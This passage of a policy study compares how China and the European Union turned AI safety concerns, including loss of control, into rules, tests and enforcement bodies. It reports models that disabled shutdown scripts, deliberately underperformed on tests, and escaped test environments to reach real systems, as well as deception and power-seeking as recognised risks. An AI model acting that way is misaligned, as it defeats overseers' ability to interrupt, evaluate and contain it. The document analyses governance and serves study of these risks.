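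A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess its security and register it with the regulator. TC260's instructions for the assessment, published in February 2024, cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Other groups include discrimination and violations of privacy. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions. It also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse and a set that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and may refuse no more than 5 percent of the second, so a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that declines to discuss China at all.

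The same instructions tell companies to be wary of AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but TC260 set no test for these abilities. Although a company could fail registration if its model joked about a leader, nobody would check whether the model obeyed a command to stop.

The instructions were formally only guidance, but officials used them to judge registrations, so companies had little choice but to follow them. In China, a standard's practical force depends heavily on whether a compulsory procedure relies on it.

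Some of the binding rules protect the public, not just the Party. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, which helps against ordinary fraud as well as political fakes. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a human personality. Final rules followed in 2026. The draft required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over when a user talks about suicide.

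The closest thing to a binding rule on loss of control may be the ethics review that the science ministry and other agencies introduced in 2023. Outside experts must review certain research projects a second time, including those developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people's safety or health is at stake. Projects developing algorithms that can mobilize public opinion also need this second review, so here too political and technical concerns are combined.

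China has no general AI law. The legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in late 2025, but the clause creates no new duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader legislation.

### From a distant scenario to reported incidents

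TC260 has released a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during the national cybersecurity week. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the latest version, says that the committee drafted it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. That agency, best known for censorship, thus also oversees China's most detailed official text on loss of control.

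In version 1.0, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. They put this last in a list of indirect effects that also included job losses and the electricity use of data centres. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration because it mostly set out goals and principles.

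Version 2.0 added the possibility that AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and then seeks power, as well as the principle of "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's constant focus on information content. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website, according to China Daily. He wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

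Version 3.0 goes further and treats some of this behaviour as having already happened. In a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", it cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that noticed a test and deliberately performed worse. It also describes models that tried to raise their test scores by breaking out of an isolated environment into real systems. This last description fits the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents. In August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, similarly got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

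The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and its safety test results harder to trust. Western alignment researchers would recognize all three problems. Because the passage has no obvious use in censorship, it is some of the best evidence that official concern about loss of control is genuine.

### What version 3.0 asks for

The preface ends its survey of new dangers with self-improving AI. The drafters write that AI has begun to accelerate its own progress, with models that optimize and recursively improve themselves. They warn that its speed and direction could exceed what humans can foresee and control, and they call for vigilance.

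One page later, they name innovation and development as the "first priority" (第一要务). The phrase echoes a Party slogan that calls development its first priority in governing, so it may be partly a ritual. In the same sentence, they describe preventing risk as both the starting point and the goal, so readers who care most about safety can quote it too. The sentence also includes a promise to "actively study" shared international rules on catastrophic risks, but studying rules doesn't commit anyone to adopting them.

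The fifth principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control at all times. It names agents that behave uncontrollably as a prominent risk. The first principle adds human survival to the things officials should act quickly to protect, along with the public's rights and national security. But that principle begins by recommending tolerance towards new products, and regulatory "sandboxes" where companies can make mistakes under supervision.

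Under the framework, officials should also grade risks and match their measures to the grade. The grade depends partly on how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A translation app for tourists would rank low, while an agent that controls a whole province's electricity supply would rank high on all three criteria. This approach makes sense for most products but works less well for a very capable model that is still in the laboratory. Such a model has no users, so it might get a low grade on two of the three criteria, even though the escapes that the drafters describe began in tests.

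Agents get the most new attention. An appendix on managing their risks fills about nine pages in Chinese, roughly as much as all the guidance for developers, operators and users combined. The main text divides the dangers into four groups, which a travel-booking agent can illustrate:

1. *Identity and permissions.* A thief takes over the agent's login, or its owner gives it access to a whole bank account when it only needed to buy a train ticket.
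2. *Reasoning and planning.* The agent misunderstands the request, or someone redirects it to a different goal.
3. *Tools.* A booking site that the agent consults sends back false data or hidden instructions.
4. *Memory.* The agent stores something false, or something private, and uses it months later.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told state television that agents had caused a structural change, because what they do online can now affect the physical world. In the same interview, reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he says the framework is guidance rather than compulsory law, but regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise a company. Companies therefore have some reason to comply, and Wen adds that compliance may win them customers' trust.

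Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, acknowledges in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped draft the framework, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies check the results and regulators inspect a sample. This system resembles the content assessment, except that no registration depends on passing.

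The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies had already issued a separate document on agents in May 2026. It says developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk. But it is a set of "implementation opinions", a type of Chinese policy document that guides agencies and companies and usually carries no penalties. According to Sinocism's translation of the preamble, the document aims to carry out the AI+ initiative and promote the standardized use and innovative development of agents.

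| Concern | Main instruments | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Politically forbidden content | Rules on generative AI, registration of chatbots | Binding |
| Fakes and unlabelled AI content | Rules on deepfakes and labelling | Binding |
| Dependence on AI companions | Rules on humanlike chatbots | Binding |
| Highly autonomous systems that affect safety or health | Ethics review of research | Binding |
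| Misbehaving agents | Opinions of May 2026, Framework 3.0 | Guidance |
| Loss of control and other catastrophic risks | Framework 3.0, CAICT's tests | Guidance and voluntary tests |

### An institute for foreign audiences

China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched in Paris in February 2025, at an event alongside the international AI summit where Vance declined to talk about AI safety. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first and describes the organization as a research network.

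It is a coalition of existing institutions. Singer and colleagues name Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT among them. They were surprised that it also includes the China Center for Information Industry Development, which mainly promotes industry and has little connection to AI. They suggest that the center might provide administrative support or represent the development side among the safety experts.

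CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. It shows few signs of testing models itself, although several of its members test them, and it cannot order companies to do anything. Its leaders credibly claim official support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship with the government. They suspect that the government backs it mostly to have a voice in international discussions, not out of deep concern about safety.

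Some prominent Chinese scientists and policy figures seem deeply concerned about the risks of AI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told the 2024 World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and warned the UN Security Council about the same risk. Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, co-wrote an article in *Science* about an irreversible loss of control over AI. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a security centre at Tsinghua, led work in 2019 on a set of principles that included controllable AI. These people have better access to China's leaders than most Western campaigners have to their own.

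Chinese scientists had discussed catastrophic AI risks since at least the late 2010s, but they took the idea of an institute from Britain and the United States, which announced theirs at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Britain had invited China to the summit despite considerable controversy. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers welcomed the suggestion of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage on public safety threats such as pandemics. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not loss of control over AI.

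Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the official institute, and some set up websites that presented them as if they already were. Creating a coalition meant that the government did not have to choose one of them and that Chinese developers did not face inspection by a new body.

Concordia AI organizes safety discussions, contributes to international reports, explains Chinese policy to foreigners and runs a platform that evaluates frontier models. Its *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, Concordia AI found that the platform's risk scores had risen several times over and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It has no power to make companies respond to such findings.

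### A medium-to-low priority

CAICT, unlike CnAISDA, both advises a ministry and tests models. In its 2025 report, CAICT acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. AI Safety in China reports this ranking alongside CAICT's finding that most of the coding models it tested had insufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

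Likelihood is only part of what makes a risk important. A 1 percent chance of an accident that kills a million people has the same expected death toll as a certain accident that kills ten thousand. And if a remedy takes ten years to develop, work on it has to start before the danger is close. CAICT could reply that regulators have few experts, who know how to reduce fraud and data leaks but not how to control a system more capable than themselves. This is a reasonable argument for dealing with fraud first, but a weaker one for leaving loss of control until later, because learning how to prevent it requires research.

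CAICT soon did more about the risk than its ranking might suggest. In February 2026, it added tests for frontier risks, including deception and loss of control, to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. This is consistent with the ranking, because a few extra tests require few resources. TC260 had also created a working group on AI safety, which could turn parts of the framework into detailed standards.

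The benchmark puts limited pressure on companies. CAICT works with an industry alliance that gets developers to take part, and in July 2025 it published evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models and that most of the reported results are anonymous. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also prevents a hospital choosing between two models from finding out which one behaved deceptively in testing.

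### Two readings of Chinese AI safety

On one reading, China takes catastrophic AI risk seriously. In his July 2026 speech, Xi spoke of loss of control, his first known mention of it in connection with AI specifically. A year earlier, Premier Li Qiang had told the same conference that humans should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, and in January 2025 another of China's top seven officials had warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements like these to argue that China is willing to coordinate. MIRI campaigns for a global halt, so it has a reason to look for encouraging quotations. But the statements are real, come from senior officials, and have become more specific over time.

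The other reading is that political control still defines Chinese safety work. According to Lee, the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration favor control, while the industry ministry and the main planning agency favor speed. The people at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and in universities who focus on frontier risks appear to have far less authority than either group. Companies also have an incentive to put political control first. Politically sensitive output can endanger a Chinese developer's business now, so it is easy to postpone work on preventing a catastrophe that may never happen.

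Chinese officials have also shown little interest in slowing AI development. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". Officials may have suspected that a slowdown proposed by an American company would leave the Americans ahead, so the objection doesn't prove that they think AI is safe.

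The readings are more compatible than they look, because a party that tolerates no rival centre of power has its own reasons to fear a machine that nobody controls. Arcesati finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about alignment as Western researchers understand it. She notes that an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal defined human control more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement and power. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gives perhaps the most accurate description of the leadership before the spring of 2026, as having raised the subject without deciding what to think about it.

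The political reading describes the binding rules much better. China addresses loss of control with a principle, a working group and some voluntary tests, but it controls forbidden content with a regulator, a compulsory assessment and penalties. This could change quickly, because China already has a procedure that can keep a chatbot off the market, and officials could add a shutdown test to it without creating a new agency. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. If those tests cover only content and cyberattacks, the case for the political reading will be stronger.

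### What the development vision explains

The 2017 vision fits the adoption targets, the sandboxes, the treatment of foreign export controls as a safety risk, and an institute that represents China abroad but places no burden on developers at home. It explains the content rules less well, because the Party censored newspapers and websites long before it had a plan for AI. The Cyberspace Administration already had the staff and legal powers to censor online content, was used to doing so, and extended the practice to chatbots. A one-party state with a different vision of AI would probably have censored chatbots too.

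The growing attention to loss of control has other causes. Xiaomeng Lu, also in DigiChina, writes that officials saw foundation model safety as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. They became more interested as those models approached the frontier, partly because a country that wants to lead in AI has to engage with other countries' worries. Much of the vocabulary came from scientists with foreign contacts, and the examples came from reports of models that escaped from tests. The development vision may still explain why the results are mostly guidance. But Trump also refused to require licences for frontier models in the United States, which has a different political system and a vision of AI as a race, so a national vision may not be needed to explain reluctance to burden a leading industry.

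## Whose safety concerns became institutions in the European Union?

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been able to fine a company that neglects the risk of losing control of its most advanced AI models. In the United States only a few states have anything similar, and China still handles the subject mostly through guidance. The Union's position is surprising because its officials had spent years describing AI in terms of rights, trust and the single market, and in 2019 the experts who wrote its ethics guidelines moved superintelligence to a footnote. Anyone who argues that visions of technology shape institutions has to explain how that vision led to fines over loss of control.

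### Trust as a selling point

The Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) summarizes the strategy's three pillars: more public and private investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework to strengthen European values. The key term was "human-centric" AI, which treats AI as a means to human well-being, not an end in itself. In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission promised an "ecosystem of excellence" for research and industry and an "ecosystem of trust" for the public.

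The expert group valued trust partly for commercial reasons. It wrote that people would be slow to use AI they did not trust, and hoped that ethics could become the basis of a distinctive European brand. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, explained the reasoning to the academic magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021). He said Europe had already lost the technological competition with the United States and China in some areas, but trustworthy technology might help it regain the lead if people could not trust American and Chinese products on ethical grounds.

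The belief that safety brings customers is also found outside Europe. Gina Raimondo held it in Washington, and the think tank CAICT in Beijing built its "development flywheel" on it. The European vision differs more in its means, which are rights that people can enforce and a single set of market rules for 27 countries.

By 2025 the Commission's emphasis had shifted to catching up in AI, though officials still used the word "trustworthy". At the Paris summit in February, where Vance played down AI safety, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the race for leadership in AI was far from over. In its AI Continent Action Plan that April, the Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and promised to look for ways to simplify its own AI rules. The documents of 2018 to 2020 are therefore better evidence of the vision that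 came before the law.

### What the expert group cut

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to write ethics guidelines. Their first draft, from that December, had a section on "potential longer-term concerns". At the start of the section, the members said that they had found it "highly controversial" and had not reached agreement. The examples were AI with subjective experience, AI that acts on its own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The drafters explained in a footnote that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived the self-improvement. They considered such events very unlikely on present evidence but potentially very harmful, and recommended research to reduce the uncertainty.

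The group received more than 500 comments on the draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and presented the final version in April 2019. The members had cut the section to a short paragraph that recommends regularly reassessing long-term concerns. They moved the examples to a footnote, which records that many members thought them unrealistic. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, slightly overstates the cut by saying that only the footnote remained.

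Their interviews with members give the best account of how it happened. Companies and their lobby groups held 26 of the 52 seats, and only four members were ethics experts. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI that hides that it is AI. Industry representatives successfully pressed to remove the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable".

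Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term section stayed in. Scholars who shared the group's ethical aims therefore helped to remove superintelligence, while companies removed the firm prohibitions. Floridi later co-wrote the comparison of American and Chinese ideas of a good AI society discussed above.

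Metzinger was bitter about both decisions. Metzinger (2019) had already complained, in slides for the European Parliament, that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe* reprints part of an op-ed in which he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document on the subject in the world. He accused the group of ignoring long-term risks and called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because, he argued, only people can be trustworthy.

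Metzinger had lost the argument, so his account may be one-sided, but the draft's warning confirms that there was a dispute. Worried people did have access to the group. CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019) notes that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded that Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, was one of the group's 52 members, and that two of the centre's researchers advised the group. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) recalls in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he and Metzinger drafted some text that the group did not use.

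All 52 members worked under the same official vision of trustworthy AI, but they disagreed about whether self-improving AI was a risk or science fiction. The draft had even used the vision's own method to justify the concern, arguing that a proper risk assessment must include improbable disasters. The shared vision therefore did not settle the question, and the members' beliefs about what was technically plausible probably mattered more.

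The guidelines were soft law, and they poorly predicted the binding law that followed. Several of the deleted red lines came back in the AI Act, which bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition and requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine.

### A safety law for products and rights

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Unusually, the Act applies the methods used to regulate lifts and toys to matters such as discrimination. The Union's legal powers help explain this approach.

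The Union has only the powers that its member states have given it in treaties. It has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights binds its institutions without giving them new powers. But Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonize national laws so that goods and services can move freely between countries. If Italy and Poland each wrote their own rules for hiring software, a company would need two versions of its product, and the Union could harmonize the rules. Article 114 is the main legal basis of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, has the same basis. The Act's stated aims begin with the working of the internal market, followed by the uptake of trustworthy AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

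As designed, the Act treats a program that ranks job applicants as high-risk because it affects people's access to work. The company selling it must assess the dangers, check its training data for bias, keep technical records and design the program so that a person can oversee and override it. The company then declares that the program meets the requirements and adds a CE mark, which also appears on toys. It can then sell the program in every member state. The Act adds no new duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

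Rights are harder to test than products. An engineer can test a lift cable by hanging ten times the permitted weight on it, but there is no equivalent test for fairness in hiring, which depends on who applies and what the country's law counts as discrimination. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the expert group who wanted stricter rules still welcomed the white paper's plan to check products before they reach the market, but objected to its division of AI into high-risk uses and everything else.

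The treaties also explain some gaps. Member states kept responsibility for national security, so the Act exempts military and intelligence uses. The Union has no counterpart to the NSA, so it could not have assigned the testing of frontier models to one, whatever its vision of AI.

Another gap came from product law. Under the 2021 proposal, a system's risk depended mainly on its intended purpose, but a large language model can write a poem, a cover letter or a computer virus without its developer intending any of them in particular. The proposal contained no duties for the developers of such models.

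### How general-purpose models entered the bill

The argument for closing this gap began before ChatGPT, though ChatGPT usually gets the credit. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, urged the Union to cover general-purpose AI. The member states' governments, which share lawmaking power with the European Parliament, included it in the position they adopted on December 6, 2022, only six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT drew more attention to the issue. In June 2023 Parliament voted for a separate set of duties for the developers of "foundation models".

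The supporters of these duties agreed on little else. The Future of Life Institute worried that people might lose control of AI systems. Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, and other critics of the industry signed a policy brief in April 2023 that also called for covering general-purpose AI, but they were concerned about bias, exploited workers and developers who pass responsibility on to their customers. Small European technology companies had a more practical concern, which was that someone who builds an app on another company's model cannot fix the model.

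This complicates Oldenburg and Papyshev's argument that stories about existential risk and stories about present harm each narrow the options policymakers consider. In Brussels, people who told either story asked for much the same clause. They could do so because it specified who had to act but left open which danger mattered most.

Among the opponents, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft argued that duties should fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. More than 150 executives, including those of Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned in an open letter that Parliament's text would damage European competitiveness.

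The most dangerous opposition came late, from inside the Union. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a young national company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, which hoped to compete with the Americans. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral. The three governments had signed up to the same European vision, yet they nearly removed this part of the law. The negotiators reached a deal in December, but Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) notes that fears of a veto by the three governments lasted until the member states' representatives approved the text on February 2, 2024.

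### The systemic-risk tier

The December compromise set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the few that might pose systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with serious effects on matters such as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Lawmakers already knew the term from the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services.

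The EU classifies these models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the figure is

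operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU threshold but far below the 10^26 operations in Biden's revoked order and in California's law.

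Computation is a useful test because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. But it is a crude measure, since better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations, and a model can improve further when it has more time to reason after training. The Act partly allows for this. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it, for example after an alert from its scientific advisers. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

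Developers of models in this tier must notify the Commission, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. In the preamble, lawmakers gave examples of systemic risks, including help with weapons, discrimination, models that copy themselves, and problems controlling a model that does not follow human intent.

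### The Safety and Security chapter

The duty to "assess and mitigate" is general, so the Act provides for a code of practice that explains how to meet it. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from about a thousand participants and published it in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known advocates of taking extinction risk seriously, chaired one of the working groups. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

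Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The drafters described loss of control as people becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They listed a model's deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having its goals changed among the possible causes, which is much stronger language than Metzinger's footnote of 2018.

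In outline, a signatory that plans to release such a model must:

1. Write a framework that defines levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and sets out the safeguards needed at each level.
2. Test the model for each risk, usually with the help of independent evaluators, and work out how harm could actually come about.
3. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and hold back or restrict the model if it is not.
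4. Protect the model's weights (its parameters) against theft by outsiders or employees, and against a model that tries to copy itself out.
5. Send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, and report serious incidents afterwards, within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted.

This is more demanding than any American or Chinese rule on the subject. But the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable, though that decision can be challenged later, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to release the model.

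The drafters' treatment of fundamental rights was more surprising. Early drafts gave discrimination a firmer place, and civil society groups protested when a later draft made it optional. In the final version, a company must consider whether its model creates systemic risks to fundamental rights, but it may conclude that there are none. It can't dismiss the four named risks this way, so it must always look into whether its model could seek power, but it has to look into discrimination only if it finds a reason to.

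Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still show that it meets the same duties under the Act some other way, and Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that it can expect more questions than a signatory.

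### What the AI Office can do, and has done

The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of January 24, 2024, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the office could only talk to companies until August 2, 2026, when its powers to enforce those duties began. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists loss of control among the risks providers must address and says the rules cover the recent public concern about "AI acting outside human control".

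The office is supposed to escalate gradually, starting with technical discussions, which the European Commission's guidance for companies calls the "first tool of choice". If those are not enough, the office can demand information, then access to a model for its own tests, then specific safeguards. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion, while California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

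Two incidents in July 2026 made the new powers urgent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the Union learned of the OpenAI incident from a company's blog post.

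The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the requests mostly concerned safety and copyright, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a step that may precede a formal investigation.

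Regnier was blunter on September 11, when he said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control and mentioned recalls (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient.

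Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing on models that a company has not yet put on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. If the exemption applies, the Union's rules on loss of control would not cover some of the clearest examples so far. The Code asks signatories to manage risk during development as well, but a court might not let a voluntary code extend the Act.

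The office is also small. Soares gives its staff as 145, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provided some help with the Mythos model, to which Anthropic offered it access, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the companies concerned are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in 2026, Trump accused the Union of robbing American companies and threatened it with "a very big price".

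### The Digital Omnibus

The rules for frontier models took effect on schedule, but the Union postponed many others through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which became law in July 2026. The table shows the resulting timetable, with dates from the European Commission.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of rules for general-purpose models, including loss of control | August 2026 | Unchanged |
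| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse images | None | December 2026 |

In the preamble to the new law, the European Union blames the delay on technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point. The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff in using AI and narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. The Commission can now limit the AI Act's requirements where they overlap with product law that already gives equivalent protection.

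Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program must therefore wait 16 months longer for the Act's main protections, while the rules on uncontrollable models are already enforceable. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from a vision centred on rights. The reasons seem mostly practical. The high-risk rules affect thousands of companies and depend on standards bodies and 27 national governments. The systemic-risk rules affect a few large developers, their code of practice was ready, and a single office in Brussels enforces them.

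### Did a rights-based vision shut out existential risk?

Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the AI Act as a law about present harms rather than speculative future ones. This fit the 2021 bill and still fits most of the articles, but not the systemic-risk tier. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is binding, even though the Code is voluntary, and the Commission treats loss of control as one of those risks.

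Existential risk in the strict sense has a weaker position, because neither the Act nor the Code contains a duty that refers to human extinction, and a company could comply by preventing much smaller losses of control. Europe's leaders have still discussed the subject. In her State of the Union address of September 13, 2023, during negotiations on the Act, von der Leyen read out the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and called for a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one for climate change. In the same speech she offered European start-ups access to the Union's supercomputers, so the warning evidently did not reduce her support for AI development.

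The speech shows that the head of an institution committed to human-centric AI could quote the extinction warning without seeming to see a conflict. It is weaker evidence of influence on policy. Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models three months before the speech, and the French and German governments, apparently unmoved by it, resisted those duties two months afterward.

A defender of the theory could reply that loss of control was always part of the vision. "Human agency and oversight" comes first among the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines, and Virkkunen used similar words in October 2026 when she said that AI must remain under human direction. This is partly right, because the vocabulary made the new concern easier to adopt. But the experts who wrote the guidelines mostly meant that a person should be able to understand and overrule a particular decision, and many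 of them thought superintelligence was unrealistic. If human-centric AI fits both the footnote of 2019 and the chapter of 2025, no one could have used it to predict which would appear.

The product-safety tradition explains more. European law has long required manufacturers to look for foreseeable dangers before they sell a product, including dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Once enough officials believed that loss of control was foreseeable, they already had a legal form for addressing it. Industry matters too, since most of the costs fall on foreign companies, and the governments that resisted most had companies of their own at stake.

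Timing may have mattered as much as either. ChatGPT appeared after the Commission had proposed the bill but before Parliament had taken a position. If it had appeared two years later, the Union would probably already have had a finished law about hiring software and medical devices, and advocates of rules on loss of control would have had to ask for an amendment during a campaign to simplify the Act.

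## Whose safety concerns became institutions in Japan?

In November 2026, a Japanese government panel outlined a bill that would put binding duties on providers of the most capable AI, with penalties for companies that defy the state. Until then, Japan had looked like the clearest case of a national vision leading to gentle regulation. For two decades its governments had described intelligent machines as helpers for an ageing country with too few workers, and its 2025 AI law contains no fines. This vision had hardly changed by the time of the outline, so something else must explain the bill, and perhaps the soft law before it.

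### A robot in the family

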